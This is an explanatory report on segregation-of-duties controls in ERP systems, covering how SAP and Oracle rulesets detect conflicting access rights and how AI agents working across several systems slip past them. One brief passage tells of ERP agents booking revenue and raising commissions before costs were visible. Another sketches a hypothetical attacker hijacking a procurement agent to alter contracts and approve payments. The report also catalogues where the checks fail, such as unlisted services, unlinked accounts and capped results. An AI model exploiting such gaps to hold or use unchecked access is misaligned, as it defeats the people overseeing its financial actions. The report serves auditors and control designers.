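# Conflicting access rights of AI agents in ERP systems, and what segregation-of-duties rulesets can detect

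## Segregation of duties, ERP systems and AI agents

Segregation of duties (SoD) means dividing a business process so that no single party can both commit and conceal a fraud or error. A paper office could do this by requiring two signatures on a cheque. Most large companies now do it in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that records their purchasing, payments, accounting, stock and payroll. SAP and Oracle are two of the main suppliers. An ERP system divides duties through access rights, because anyone who can open the payment screen can pay, whatever their job title. Companies therefore use software that compares each person's rights with a list of rights that nobody should hold together. That list now also has to cover AI agents, which can read invoices, change records and start transactions, sometimes in several systems during one task.

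Under the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Federal Internal Control Standards*, managers at federal agencies separate authority over a transaction, custody of the money or goods, and the accounting for it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, though GAO concedes that two employees who collude can still defeat the arrangement.

### From new supplier to payment

Buying and paying follow a set order. Someone first creates a master record for the supplier in the ERP system, with a name, an address and the bank account that will receive the money. A buyer places an order, and a colleague confirms that the goods arrived. A clerk enters the supplier's invoice, and a manager approves it, ideally after comparing it with the order and the delivery. Finally, someone in finance releases the payment, often in a payment run, which sends payments for many due invoices to the bank at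 once.

Organisations divide this chain at different points. The University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties* separates the person who requests a purchase from the person who approves it, and the approver from the person who authorises payment. *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, starts earlier in the chain, separating employees who create and maintain supplier records from those who process invoices. It also separates those who order assets from those who confirm their delivery.

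Suppose a clerk can both maintain supplier records and release payments. The clerk invents a cleaning company and creates a supplier record for it, using a personal bank account. When a plausible invoice for a modest sum arrives by post, a colleague finds the supplier on file and enters the invoice, the manager approves it as a routine expense, and the clerk releases the money. First Reference's *Segregation of duties and accounts payable* describes an easier version, in which the clerk temporarily changes a real supplier's bank details so that a payment goes to the clerk's own account. This version needs no false invoice, because the clerk diverts a correctly approved payment for goods that the supplier delivered. If the clerk then restores the old bank details, the supplier's record looks normal again, and the first sign of trouble may be a payment reminder from the supplier.

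Such schemes do happen. *Three Vendor Audits Every AP Team Should Be Running*, from IOFM, a training body for accounts-payable staff, cites a Facebook employee who created and approved fraudulent suppliers and invoices for years. Single cases cannot show how often conflicting rights lead to loss.

The same pair of rights also lets an honest mistake through. A clerk who swaps two digits in a bank account number and later releases the payment will probably see the number they expect. A colleague checking it against the supplier's letter has a fair chance of noticing the error. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* lists less fraud as a benefit of the practice, and also fewer errors, because a second person takes part. Preventing errors gets less attention than preventing theft, but it matters a good deal for software, which can send money to the wrong place without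 any intent to steal.

### Entitlements, roles and rulesets

An entitlement is any right to act or read in a system, such as the right to change a supplier's bank details. Oracle also uses the word for a named group of access points, which are roles, privileges or defined paths to them that a rule can test for. This report uses the broad sense unless Oracle's is stated. Administrators usually bundle entitlements into roles that follow job functions, rather than granting them one at a time, and a user who receives a role inherits everything in it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains this inheritance and warns that roles increase risk when they give people more access than their work requires.

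A toxic combination is a set of two or more entitlements that are acceptable separately but dangerous when one party holds them together. It can arise when an employee moves from purchasing to finance and keeps the old role. A single role can also contain one. In Oracle's *Segregation of Duties*, part of a security guide for an older release of its Fusion Applications, the Accounts Payable Supervisor job role includes both creating invoices and creating payments, so anyone who receives that role has the conflict from the first day.

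A ruleset lists the combinations of conflicting access rights that an access-risk tool looks for in users and roles. SAP's *Building a Rule Set*, a lesson on its Access Control product, includes an entry for users who can both maintain supplier master data and initiate payment runs. Another entry covers users who can edit salary data and process the payroll, which would let them raise their own pay. SAP supplies ready-made rulesets and describes them as templates. The people who run each business process are supposed to decide which combinations matter in their company, and technical staff then translate those decisions into the detailed permissions that the software can test.

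When a user matches a rule, the company does not have to remove the access. A branch office with two people in finance, for example, cannot split five tasks among five employees, so it can adopt a mitigating control, which is a check accepted in place of removing the toxic combination. For the clerk above, First Reference suggests that an independent person review reports of changes to supplier records, or of the bank accounts used for electronic payments. Oracle's tool lets a company waive a violation for one user, for a whole policy, or for a policy within one business unit. *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, by the accounting firm BDO, emphasizes whether the company understands a conflict, has consciously accepted it and has effective mitigation in place. Because the user keeps the conflicting rights, a mitigating control's effectiveness depends on how carefully someone performs it.

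### Checks before and after a grant of access

A company can test for toxic combinations before or after it grants access. In Oracle's example of a check beforehand, someone requests a payables role for an employee. The software compares the request with the SoD policies and finds that the employee would be able to create both an invoice and a payment. The company can then reject the request, or approve it and accept the risk. However, according to Oracle's guide, the policies do not apply when an administrator defines a role, so a conflict within a role can go undetected until someone requests the role.

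A check afterwards examines the access that people already have. SAP's tool can run one on demand or as an offline batch job. Such checks are necessary because access changes between reviews, and BDO lists role changes, reorganisations, system updates and temporary access as causes of new conflicts. GAO, writing about controls in general, tells managers to consider prevention first because it is generally the most cost-efficient use of resources, and notes that detection works only if somebody corrects the problem in time. An annual review in December, for example, comes too late to stop the clerk from using the two rights in March.

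Both kinds of check concern what a user could do and don't establish what the user has done. A person may hold a toxic combination for ten years and never misuse it.

A company can also leave access rights unchanged and enforce segregation when a user acts. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* calls this dynamic separation, as opposed to static separation, which defines roles that the same user cannot exercise. Under the two-person rule, its example of dynamic separation, any authorised user may take the first step and any other authorised user may take the second. A clerk could then hold the rights to enter and approve invoices, and the system would refuse only the approval of an invoice that the clerk had entered. The rule depends on two user accounts representing two parties. That is usually a safe assumption for employees, but it may not be for an AI agent that can work through more than one account.

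### AI agents, connectors and embedded assistants

Six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States describe AI agents in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An agent combines an AI model, typically a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), with external tools, data sources, memory and some means of planning. A user states a goal, such as clearing the backlog of unpaid invoices. The model selects a tool, such as a search of open invoices, and uses the result to select the next step, continuing until it reaches the goal or stops. An agent with the right tools and privileges can post an invoice, whereas a chatbot without tools can only draft a message about it.

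Companies have automated parts of accounting for decades, mostly with scripts that repeat fixed steps. An AI agent's steps are not fixed in advance, so a reviewer cannot predict them by reading a script. The reviewer can still establish which tools the agent has and what those tools can access.

A connector is a link that lets an agent read or act in another system. Oracle's ERP system, NetSuite, offers one. Oracle's *Get Started with the NetSuite AI Connector Service* explains how outside AI products, including Claude and ChatGPT, can use it to work directly with NetSuite data and functions. The connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Oracle supplies a standard set of tools, and customers can build more. According to Oracle's *How to Configure and Secure the NetSuite AI Connector Service*, the connector applies the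 user and role permissions already defined in NetSuite. These permissions limit what the agent can do in NetSuite, but not what it can do through its other connectors.

An embedded assistant is an AI agent supplied inside an ERP product, such as Oracle's Payables Agent. According to Oracle's *AI Agents*, this agent takes in invoices from email, supplier portals and PDF files, extracts the data, matches the invoices to purchase orders and receipts, and creates the accounting entries. One piece of software now performs several steps that a company might once have divided among two or three employees. Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes the aim as near-touchless processing, from invoice capture to readiness for payment.

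An embedded assistant can reach beyond its own ERP system. SAP's *Joule Agents* lists other agents and third-party applications among the tools available to the agents of Joule, SAP's assistant. Embedded assistants and outside agents differ more clearly in who supplies them and how they connect to the ERP system. An embedded assistant comes with the ERP product, and its supplier can build it around that product's own permissions. An outside agent connects through a connector or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and the ERP system has no record of what else the agent can access.

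Software suppliers disagree about how far to open that channel. Terms quoted in *SAP API Policy 2026* bar AI systems that plan or execute sequences of API calls, except through routes that SAP has endorsed. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) gave June 9, 2026 as the start of enforcement. In slides explaining the policy, SAP (2026) cited "shadow agents" that can bypass security perimeters and traffic that its interfaces were not built to handle. Forrester also saw a commercial motive. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, instead made its data, workflows and actions available to outside agents in April 2026, according to Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* (2026). A company that runs both products may therefore have agents that connect to each one by a different route.

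### One agent in several systems

Rulesets were developed for employees and for one ERP system at a time. BDO says that past reviews often centred on conflicts within a single platform, and that a user with no apparent conflict in any one system may still influence several stages of a process that crosses systems. This weakness is older than AI agents, and security specialists knew of it. The text of a NIST control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* calls for organisations to consider all their systems when they write SoD policy, because violations can span them. SAP's tool lets an administrator mark a business task for use in cross-system rules.

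Agents make the old weakness harder to tolerate, because they are used largely to work across systems. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agent designs, observes that agents in enterprises encounter data and authority spread over systems with different identities, and that segregation of duties has to hold even where an agent could get around it with another tool.

A company may keep supplier records in a separate procurement application and pay from its ERP system, with an agent that has an account in each. A test of the procurement application finds an account that maintains suppliers, and a test of the ERP system finds an account that releases payments. Neither test reports a conflict, yet the agent has the same two rights as the clerk with the invented cleaning company. The agent can do damage with them by mistake. If it misreads a bank account number on a scanned letter, it can write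 the wrong number into the supplier's record and then pay that account without anyone else checking the number in between.

An outsider could also exploit the combination. The six cyber agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Each element in the scenario is an ordinary design choice. The agencies also warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents.

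*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), by two PwC consultants, describes a technology company with separate agents in Salesforce, Oracle, Workday and SAP. Every access review passed, and no single agent held conflicting access. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which sales commissions exceeded the margin on the deal, because the agents had booked revenue and raised commissions before the cost of outside services was fully visible. The account is an illustration rather than evidence, since the company is unnamed and there is no data that a reader could check. Linking one agent's accounts across systems would expose a procurement agent that can both create a supplier and pay it, but it would have found nothing at this company, because the problem arose from the sequence of actions taken by four agents.

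## How SAP and Oracle rulesets detect conflicting rights

A user of an ERP system may be able to pay suppliers through several screens and interfaces, each with its own technical permissions, so a ruleset has to translate every duty into the rights that make it possible. Errors in this translation can cause false alarms, where the tool reports an account that could not misuse the conflicting duties, or misses, where it fails to report one that could.

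### Functions, actions and permissions in SAP

SAP Access Control stores each toxic combination as an access risk, which joins two or more functions. A function is a business task, such as maintaining suppliers, and it lists the actions through which a user could perform that task. An action can be a transaction, a Web Dynpro application, a Fiori app or an OData service. A transaction is a program that a user opens with a short code. SAP PRESS's *Rulesets in SAP Access Control* includes FK02, which changes supplier records, and FB60, which posts suppliers' invoices, among its examples. Web Dynpro applications and Fiori apps run in a browser, and Fiori is the newer design. Other software, including the Fiori apps, reads and changes SAP data through OData services, which have no screens of their own.

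A user who can open a transaction may still be unable to do much with it, because SAP also checks permissions. A permission consists of an authorization object and values for that object's fields. In an example from SAP PRESS, access to SU01, the transaction for managing user accounts, counts as critical only if the user also has the object S_USER_GRP with activity 01, 02, 05 or 06. Activity 03 (display) is not on that list, so a helpdesk worker who can only look up accounts does not meet the condition.

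A user matches a risk if they hold at least one action, with its permissions, from each of the risk's functions. For example, having one way to change suppliers and one way to pay them is enough. The tool can check for the combination across all of a user's roles or within a single role.

The tool tests the actions listed in a function, whatever the function is called. SAP's lesson builds its risk about suppliers and payment runs from functions named "Maintain Vendor Master Data" and "Process Vendor Invoices". If a company put only invoice transactions into the invoice function, the tool would report clerks who can enter invoices but cannot pay them, and it would miss a clerk who can change suppliers and release payments. Anyone who relies on a clean report therefore needs to have read the lists of actions behind it.

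### How one risk becomes thousands of rules

SAP's tool does not test users against the risk in the form in which a manager would write it down. It first generates a separate rule for every combination of one action from each function. SAP PRESS shows this with a risk that separates purchase orders from goods receipts and has two transactions in each function. Suppose that the order function contains ME21N, which creates an order, and ME22N, which changes one, and call the two receipt transactions R1 and R2. The tool then generates four rules:

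- ME21N with R1
- ME21N with R2
- ME22N with R1
- ME22N with R2

A user who holds any one of these pairs, with the required permissions, matches the risk. For a risk with k functions the formula is

number of rules = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ × s

where a₁ to aₖ are the numbers of actions in the functions, and s is the number of systems to which the risk applies. The purchasing example gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 rules on one system and 12 on three.

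Real functions are much longer. SAP's *Rule Generation*, a page from the manual for the old version 5.3, has a risk labelled P086 with functions of 21, 46 and 34 actions on three systems. That makes 21 × 46 × 34 × 3 = 98,532 rules, more than twice the 46,656 that version 5.3 allowed for one risk. (The error message puts the limit at 46,655.)

The odd limit comes from the way SAP numbers its rules. In an example from alessandr0, a contributor to SAP's community site, the rule is numbered F001001. F001 identifies the risk, and the last three characters identify the combination of actions. Each of those three characters can be a digit or a letter, which allows 36³, or 46,656, combinations. The limit in SAP's manual for version 10 is 1,679,615, one less than 36⁴, which would make sense if SAP had added a fourth character. P086 would use about 6% of that limit. The limit may change again with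 SAP GRC for SAP HANA, a newer product that SAP expected to release generally in the third quarter of 2026, according to ERP Today's *SAP GRC for SAP HANA Update Signals Real-Time Processing Shift*.

In *Rule Generation fails*, a post on an SAP forum, a customer reports hitting the old limit with risk F001, which concerns fictitious ledger accounts and postings that hide them. Its two functions had 168 and 56 actions, or 9,408 combinations. That would fit within the limit for one system, but five systems would bring the total to 47,040, which exceeds it. The customer suspected that they had loaded the rules for every system they had.

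Large functions can still strain the server's memory under the higher limit. SAP's *Rules are not generated due to short dumps*, which covers releases up to 12.0, deals with rule generation that fails because the server runs out of memory. A change to the ruleset has no effect on the analysis until the tool has generated the rules again. If an administrator added a missing service to the supplier function and the overnight job failed, later reports would still not cover that service.

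The number of rules is also a poor measure of how strict a ruleset is. Without its 34-action function, P086 would have 2,898 rules instead of 98,532, but it would match more people, since a user would need actions from two functions instead of three. Adding an action to a function does widen the test, but one more action in P086's 21-action function adds 46 × 34 × 3 = 4,692 rules. A company that wants to cover every interface an agent might use will add many actions.

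### Action tests and permission tests

SAP's tool can apply its rules in two ways. An action test checks only whether a user can open the conflicting transactions, apps or services. A permission test also checks what the user may do in them.

*Risk "False/Positive" in rule set* (2014), a discussion on SAP's community forum, illustrates the difference with SU01, which manages user accounts, and PFCG, which manages roles. Someone with full use of both could create an account and give it any role. With only activity 03 (display), the same person can view accounts and roles but not change them. An action test still reports a conflict, a false alarm that a permission test avoids. One participant had heard on an SAP course that permission tests were better for this reason.

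Permission tests depend on more detail, though, and an error there can hide a real conflict. SAP stores activities as text, so the value for "change" is 02. If a ruleset file loses its leading zeros, perhaps in a spreadsheet, the rule requires activity 2. No user has that value, so the report shows no conflict. SAP's *Unable to retrieve the Risk Analysis result* covers analyses that find nothing among users who presumably have conflicts. Its keywords include the values 01 and 02 and the words "character" and "integer", which suggests the same kind of mismatch.

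An action test would still report the conflict, because it ignores activities. Running both tests is therefore an easy way to check the ruleset. If the action test finds hundreds of matches and the permission test finds none, a fault in the rules is more likely than a company with no conflicts.

Some false alarms remain even when a ruleset tests permissions, because the standard rules include rights to view data. SAP's standard payments function, AP01, covers FBZ0, a transaction for payment proposals, which are draft lists of payments that staff check before a run. According to SAP's *ARA*, the rule for FBZ0 includes the values for both displaying and editing a proposal. A customer also asked SAP why several standard risks use FBL5N, which only displays data. Seeing upcoming payments might help a thief time a change of bank details, but it does not let the thief pay anyone, so a company may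 reasonably remove the display values from its rules.

SAP PRESS describes a different false alarm, which arises in groups of companies. SAP gives each company in a group its own company code. For example, a user may have one role for posting supplier invoices (FB60) in company code 1000 and another for changing supplier records (FK02) in company code 2000. The tool reports a conflict, although the user cannot do both jobs for the same company. An organizational rule can prevent this false alarm by taking company codes into account. SAP PRESS advises against using such rules for every risk, mainly because they slow the analysis.

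Before filtering out that match, a business should check whether companies 1000 and 2000 share one set of bank details for any supplier they both use. If they do, a change made for company 2000 also redirects payments from company 1000, so the alarm is correct.

Another setting can cause the analysis to miss many more conflicts. SAP lets a company list certain roles and profiles as critical. A profile is a bundle of authorizations, and the best-known one, SAP_ALL, gives access to nearly everything. According to alessandr0, the risk analysis leaves out critical roles and profiles if configuration parameter 1031 is set to "yes". This keeps the report readable, since an account with SAP_ALL would match almost every rule. But the most powerful accounts can then be missing from the list of conflicts, so a company has to review them separately. Service accounts deserve attention because an administrator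 who wants to get an integration working quickly may be tempted to give it a very broad profile.

### Apps and services that no function lists

Rules are combinations of the actions listed in functions, so an action that no function lists appears in no rule. This was manageable for employees while they did most of their work through a known set of transactions, but Fiori changed that. According to SAP (2020), its risk analysis could include applications for Fiori and S/4HANA, SAP's current ERP system, only after certain updates to versions 10.1 and 12.

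Mastering SAP's *Modernizing SoD Risk Analysis* describes two layers of Fiori access. Users need authorisation for an app's OData service as well as a role that shows them the app. For example, the app for managing outgoing cheques has no permissions of its own in the ruleset, because these belong to its service, FAP_OUTGOING_CHECKS_SRV. The person who writes the function can list the app, the service or both.

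If the function lists only the app, the tool checks only whether the user has the app. That works for an employee, who needs the app to reach the service, but software can call the service directly. An agent whose account has the service and its permissions, but not the app, would match no rule based on the app, even though it could do everything the app does. An app can also use more than one service. If the rule writer picks only the most relevant one, as practitioners advise, the tool does not check the others.

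SAP's standard ruleset has had gaps of this sort. Fiori services depend on an authorization object named S_SERVICE. SAP's *Missing S_SERVICE Entries in Certain Fiori Applications (FAPP) within GRC S/4HANA Ruleset* states that some apps lack the entry and that the tool does not run the risk analysis for them. SAP's *Blank field value for Ruleset function FI12 affecting the risk result* reports that blank app and service fields in one function stop risks from appearing. A function can be used in several risks, so one blank field may weaken more than one test. Both notes concern Access Control 12.0 with the 2023 edition of S/4HANA, so the faults are fairly recent.

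Rulesets can also report too many violations. SAP's 2020 instructions list a support note about S_SERVICE causing huge numbers of them. Mistakes can also occur during set-up. Fiori names are case-sensitive, and the tool keeps case-sensitive entries in separate tables. An administrator who activates the standard rules must therefore change two configuration settings, download the rules, upload them again and regenerate them, or run a special program that fills the tables. If Fiori runs on a separate server, the tool also needs a second access-data feed.

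These details matter more for AI agents than for staff. According to SAP's *Innovation News Guide 2026* (2026), customers can build agents in Joule Studio that use MCP to draw on tools and the Agent2Agent protocol to call other agents. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) reported in October that Joule Studio was generally available, along with a gateway for agents from other suppliers. None of these agents has to open a screen. SAP's standard ruleset cannot list a service that a company has written for its own agent, because that service exists at only one customer.

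If a function is missing a service, the automated conflict report in SAP will omit the agent's access through that service until someone adds the service to the right function and regenerates the rules. An administrator can still inspect the account and see every role it holds.

### Access points, filters and paths in Oracle

Oracle's tool for Fusion applications, Advanced Access Controls, starts from roles and privileges instead of transactions. A privilege is a right to do one thing, such as submitting the payables invoice register. Oracle groups privileges into duty roles, each of which covers one part of a job, such as processing payables invoices. Job roles contain duty roles. Any of these roles or privileges can be an access point.

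*Oracle Fusion Cloud Risk Management Using Advanced Controls* (Christie, 2026) explains how an administrator uses access points to build a test called an access model. Each filter in the model selects users who hold either a particular access point or any access point in an entitlement, which is Oracle's term for a named group of access points. A user must match all the filters placed one above another (an "and" relationship) but needs to match only one of those placed side by side (an "or" relationship).

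An Oracle entitlement thus does much the same job as an SAP function. Suppose that privileges A1 and A2 both allow changes to suppliers, and B1 and B2 both allow payments. An Oracle administrator groups them into two entitlements and places one filter above the other:

(A1 or A2) and (B1 or B2)

SAP's tool would generate four rules from the same logic: A1 with B1, A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A2 with B2. The two approaches select the same users if the lists are equally complete. Oracle limits each model to three entitlement filters for performance reasons.

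Each run of a model replaces the previous run's results. Once the administrator is satisfied with the logic, they can deploy the model as a control, which keeps a record of each violation until someone resolves it.

Oracle's results show the path by which each user reaches an access point, which can determine whether a conflict is real. For example, two employees may both hold the Manage Work Terms and Assignment privilege, but one gets it through a role called View Work Terms and Assignment and can only read the data, while the other gets it through a duty role with "Manage" in its name and can change the data. A filter on the privilege alone selects both employees. SAP handles this problem with activity values, whereas an Oracle administrator can define the whole path as an access point and exclude the read-only path. According to Oracle's *User-Defined Access Points*, this feature is limited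 to data from Oracle's own cloud applications.

The exclusion has to be narrow. Christie describes a payroll privilege, Calculate Gross Earnings, that users can reach through two different roles. An administrator can exclude one path and keep the other in the analysis, but excluding the privilege by name removes both paths from the analysis, along with any genuine conflict that either creates.

### Business units and other conditions

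Oracle's conditions can also limit a model to part of a company. With the condition "Within Same Business Unit Equals Yes", the model should report a user only if both conflicting rights apply in the same business unit, such as the consumer electronics division. This condition is Oracle's counterpart to SAP's organizational rules and is easier to switch on because one condition covers every unit.

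The condition does not work equally well for all rights. Some purchasing and supplier privileges have no effect unless the user is also a "procurement agent" with the matching permission. In Oracle, a procurement agent is an employee whom the company has authorised to buy for a business unit, not an AI agent. Oracle's models leave out users who have the privilege without the permission, but they do not check which business unit the permission covers. In Christie's example, a user can create purchase agreements in one unit and supplier invoices in another. The condition should exclude this user, but the model still reports a conflict.

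The conditions can also miss a conflict, because they take their values from a set-up page that records which business units each role assignment covers, and other security settings can widen that access. Christie gives the example of a user with a receivables role for a Brazilian unit and a payables role for an Italian one. Because of such settings, the user sees data for both units in the invoice pages. A model that compares only the recorded units would treat the two roles as separate and could miss a user who can in practice do both jobs for Brazil.

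Oracle also joins conditions with "or", so separate exclusions can fail. If an administrator writes one "does not contain" condition to exclude Consumer Electronics and another to exclude Database Servers, the model still reports employees in either unit, because each employee passes the condition for the other unit. A single "matches none of" condition that names both units leaves them out as intended. "Does not contain" also discards every record with no value in the field, which can remove users whom nobody meant to exclude.

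Oracle's *Eliminate False Positives* suggests further questions for an administrator to ask before adding exclusions, such as whether the company has hidden the bank accounts tab on the supplier page. If it has, a user with the privilege to maintain suppliers may be unable to change bank details on the screen, and the administrator may want to exclude that path.

This reasoning holds for a person at a screen. But if the company hid the tab only by changing the page layout, an agent that works through a programming interface may still be able to change the account number. Before applying an exclusion to an agent's account, a company should therefore check whether the user actually lacks the access right or the page just hides the function.

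### The supplier-and-payment conflict in both tools

The clerk with the invented cleaning company can change suppliers and pay them. In SAP, the supplier function contains FK02 and the payments function contains FBZ0, so one of the generated rules joins the two transactions. In Oracle, one filter selects users with the Maintain Supplier privilege, and a filter beneath it selects users with a privilege to create payments. Both tools report the clerk. Oracle's result normally has at least two rows, one for the path to each access point.

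The SAP and Oracle tools give different results when an account's rights are less clear-cut. The table shows the results of applying each tool's documented logic to five accounts, all of which can make payments.

| Rights over suppliers | SAP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Can change suppliers in the same company or business unit | Reports a conflict | Reports a conflict |
| Can only view suppliers | Reports a false alarm by action, nothing by permission | Reports a false alarm unless a condition excludes the read-only path |
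| Can change suppliers, but only in another company or business unit | Reports a conflict unless an organizational rule excludes it | Reports a conflict, even with the "within same business unit" condition |
| Has the right to change suppliers, but lacks a further setting that makes it usable | Reports a false alarm unless a supplementary rule excludes it | Reports nothing if the missing setting is the procurement-agent permission |
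| Can change suppliers through a service that the ruleset omits | Misses the conflict | Reports a conflict if the service requires the Maintain Supplier privilege |

For the third account, Oracle's business-unit condition surprisingly fails on the conflict that companies most often use to explain segregation of duties, because Maintain Supplier is one of the privileges that require a procurement-agent permission. A large group with many business units could get many of these alarms.

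SAP's supplementary rules (fourth row) let a company test for settings outside the normal authorisations. As alessandr0 explains, the tool looks the user up in an additional table and includes or excludes them based on what it finds. The company has to build these rules itself, whereas Oracle's check for procurement agents is automatic.

The fifth account shows the main difference for agents. SAP's rules list the means of access, and someone must add each new transaction, app or service. Oracle's models test privileges, which stay the same whether a person clicks a button or a program makes a call. That should make Oracle's approach less sensitive to new interfaces, though it still depends on the filters. A model that names only the privilege the screen uses would also miss an interface that has its own privilege.

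Neither tool can help much when ordinary work requires both sides of a conflict. Oracle's ready-made model 5985 flags people who can both create suppliers and maintain their bank accounts. In *How do you eliminate the SOD conflict on 5985* (2022), a customer objects that nobody can maintain the bank accounts without the Maintain Supplier privilege, which is one half of the conflict. If the customer is right, the model flags everyone who maintains those accounts. The customer asks whether the only choice is to accept the risk and monitor transactions, which would be a mitigating control. An AI agent that maintains bank details would also match the model, and the match would not show whether its access was broader than a clerk's.

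The tools also differ in what they check when access changes. SAP's Risk Terminator, a component of Access Control, can run the risk analysis whenever an administrator edits a role or assigns one to a user. Depending on its configuration, it either reports the conflict or blocks the change. Oracle's provisioning rules can prevent a risky assignment, but they identify only conflicts between pairs of roles. To find a conflict within a single role, a company has to use an access model, whose results can be filtered for such conflicts.

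### Result limits and imported roles

A tool can apply correct rules and still return an incomplete list of conflicts. By default, Oracle's access models stop adding users at 5,000 result records, though they finish the records of users already included. If each conflict takes two records, the limit allows about 2,500 conflicts. An administrator can lower the limit or let a model exceed it.

Infor, another ERP supplier, has a similar setting in its Authorizations Insight tool. In Infor's *Analysis Settings*, a customer who analyses Infor's Lawson software can cap the number of role violations, in multiples of 1,000. The rule engine stops evaluating rules when it reaches the cap. The cap is meant to save time on large volumes of data, but rules late in the sequence may never run. An agent usually has one account among thousands, so its absence from a capped report is weak evidence that it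 has no conflicting rights.

Oracle's tool can import role assignments from Workday and Salesforce and test them alongside its own data, but the test is coarser. Oracle's models can check privileges and paths inside Fusion, but for imported applications they check only roles, so the tool can show that an account has a Workday role but not what the role permits. A role with a harmless name and one dangerous permission would pass unless the company had first examined the role in Workday. A filter on a broad role will also select people who hold a restricted version of it. Anyone who writes a rule for imported roles therefore needs to know the other application's permissions well enough to decide which roles to include.

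## How checks across several systems link accounts, and where they fail

A list that combines roles from several applications does not show who holds them. An employee may be "jsmith" in one application and "40172" in another, and an agent may have a different account name in every system it works in. A check across systems therefore needs access data from each system, rules that join a duty in one system to a duty in another, and account linking, which identifies accounts in different systems that belong to the same person or agent. If any of these is missing, the check usually shows no conflicts instead of an error message.

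### Adding up the rights of linked accounts

Suppose that a tool has linked accounts a₁ to aₙ to one party, p. The party's rights are the union of the rights of those accounts:

R(p) = R(a₁) ∪ R(a₂) ∪ … ∪ R(aₙ)

Here R(a) is the set of rights that account a holds, and the union contains every right that at least one of the accounts holds. The party has a conflict if the rights in R(p) let it perform every duty in a toxic combination.

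Take again the agent that works in both a procurement application (account P7) and the ERP system (account E3):

- R(P7) = {maintain suppliers}
- R(E3) = {release payments}

If the tool has linked the accounts, it tests the agent's combined rights, {maintain suppliers, release payments}, and the rule about suppliers and payments matches. If it has not, it tests P7 and E3 as if they belonged to different parties, each with one acceptable right, and reports no conflict, even if the access data is complete and the rule is correct.

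An extra link, by contrast, can only add rights to the union, so it may produce a false conflict but cannot hide a real one. False conflicts tend to be discovered because somebody has to investigate them, whereas no alert is sent when two accounts that should be linked are not.

The union is an upper limit on what an agent can do, because the agent may lack the tools to use some of the rights.

### Cross-system functions and connector groups in SAP

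In SAP Access Control, an administrator who creates a function sets its analysis scope to "Single System" or "Cross System". According to SAP, the "Cross System" setting can cover SAP systems and other suppliers' systems together. The administrator must also specify which systems to combine by listing their access-data feeds, which SAP calls connectors, in a connector group.

In SAP Access Control, a logical group collects systems of the same kind so that one set of rules can apply to each, while a cross-system group lets the tool combine a user's rights from different systems. Mastering SAP's *How to Detect BPC Risk in SAP Access Control*, written for version 10, explains that the groups supplied with SAP's standard ruleset are logical groups, which cannot detect cross-system risks. A company could therefore connect all its systems and activate the standard rules but still have no cross-system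 check. SAP's *Preparing the Setup of Access Analysis Service* makes the same distinction for SAP's cloud tool, Cloud Identity Access Governance.

Mastering SAP's example covers the ERP system and Business Planning and Consolidation (BPC), an SAP application that many companies use to prepare their financial statements. Someone who can both change the ledger's master data in the ERP system and post adjusting entries in BPC could distort those statements. To detect users with both permissions, the administrator copies two of SAP's standard functions, gives the copies cross-system scope and adds the BPC permissions to the posting function. The administrator then combines the two functions into a new risk and regenerates the rules.

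The example needs a workaround because BPC controls access through tasks, not transactions, and the tool does not accept a permission in a function without an action to attach it to. The administrator therefore invents a transaction, Z_BPC, with no program behind it, and gives it to every BPC user through a common role. If a user lacks this dummy transaction, the tool does not report the conflict, so Mastering SAP recommends checking the assignments before every review. A service account could easily lack it, since an administrator may set up the account separately and leave out the role that every employee receives.

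Cross-system rules also take much longer to generate. Mastering SAP describes a case in which the job went from 30 minutes to more than 30 hours because a company had marked too many risks as cross-system, and it advises limiting the functions and systems involved. That is sensible when server capacity is limited, but the tool will not compare the omitted functions across systems. Updating the rules every time somebody gives an agent access to a new service is also impractical if the job takes 30 hours.

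### Master user IDs in SAP

Accounts are easy to link when they have the same user ID in every system. When the IDs differ, SAP's tool lets an administrator choose one as the master and map the others to it. Several IDs can share one master, and administrators can upload many mappings at once. SAP's *How User Level Risk analysis works with Master User ID mapping* applies to versions 10 and 12 and also covers SuccessFactors, SAP's personnel software.

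The mapping is a list that somebody has to maintain. If a developer creates the account "svc-buyer" in a procurement application for an agent that already uses "ZAGENT_AP" in SAP, nothing in the two names shows that they belong to the same agent. Identical names can also mislead, because two unrelated programs may each have an account called "INTEGRATION".

According to SAP's support note *GRC AC*, the mapping does not work for provisioning, the step in which the tool creates accounts or assigns roles. SAP's note *Risk Analysis against Cross System and physical system for expired users* describes a fault in older versions, where the analysis reports no risks for a user whose account has expired in one of the joined systems. The expired account may be harmless, but an agent with accounts in three systems could still hold a toxic combination of access rights in the other two. A company can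 test for this fault by letting a dummy user's account expire in one system and running the analysis.

SAP's cloud identity service also assigns a Global User ID, which seems a better key than a hand-made list. According to SAP's *How to provision Global User ID from one IAS tenant to another*, the ID is unique to each tenant, or separate instance of the service. A company with several tenants may therefore have different IDs for the same user until it synchronises them.

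### Oracle's access-data feeds

Oracle's Advanced Access Controls receives data from the Fusion applications without set-up. Christie lists additional sources that a company can connect, including Oracle's products for reconciling and consolidating accounts and its cloud computing service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). For these additional sources, Oracle's *Implementing Risk Management* recommends a daily update, so an agent can use a new role for up to a day before the tool tests it.

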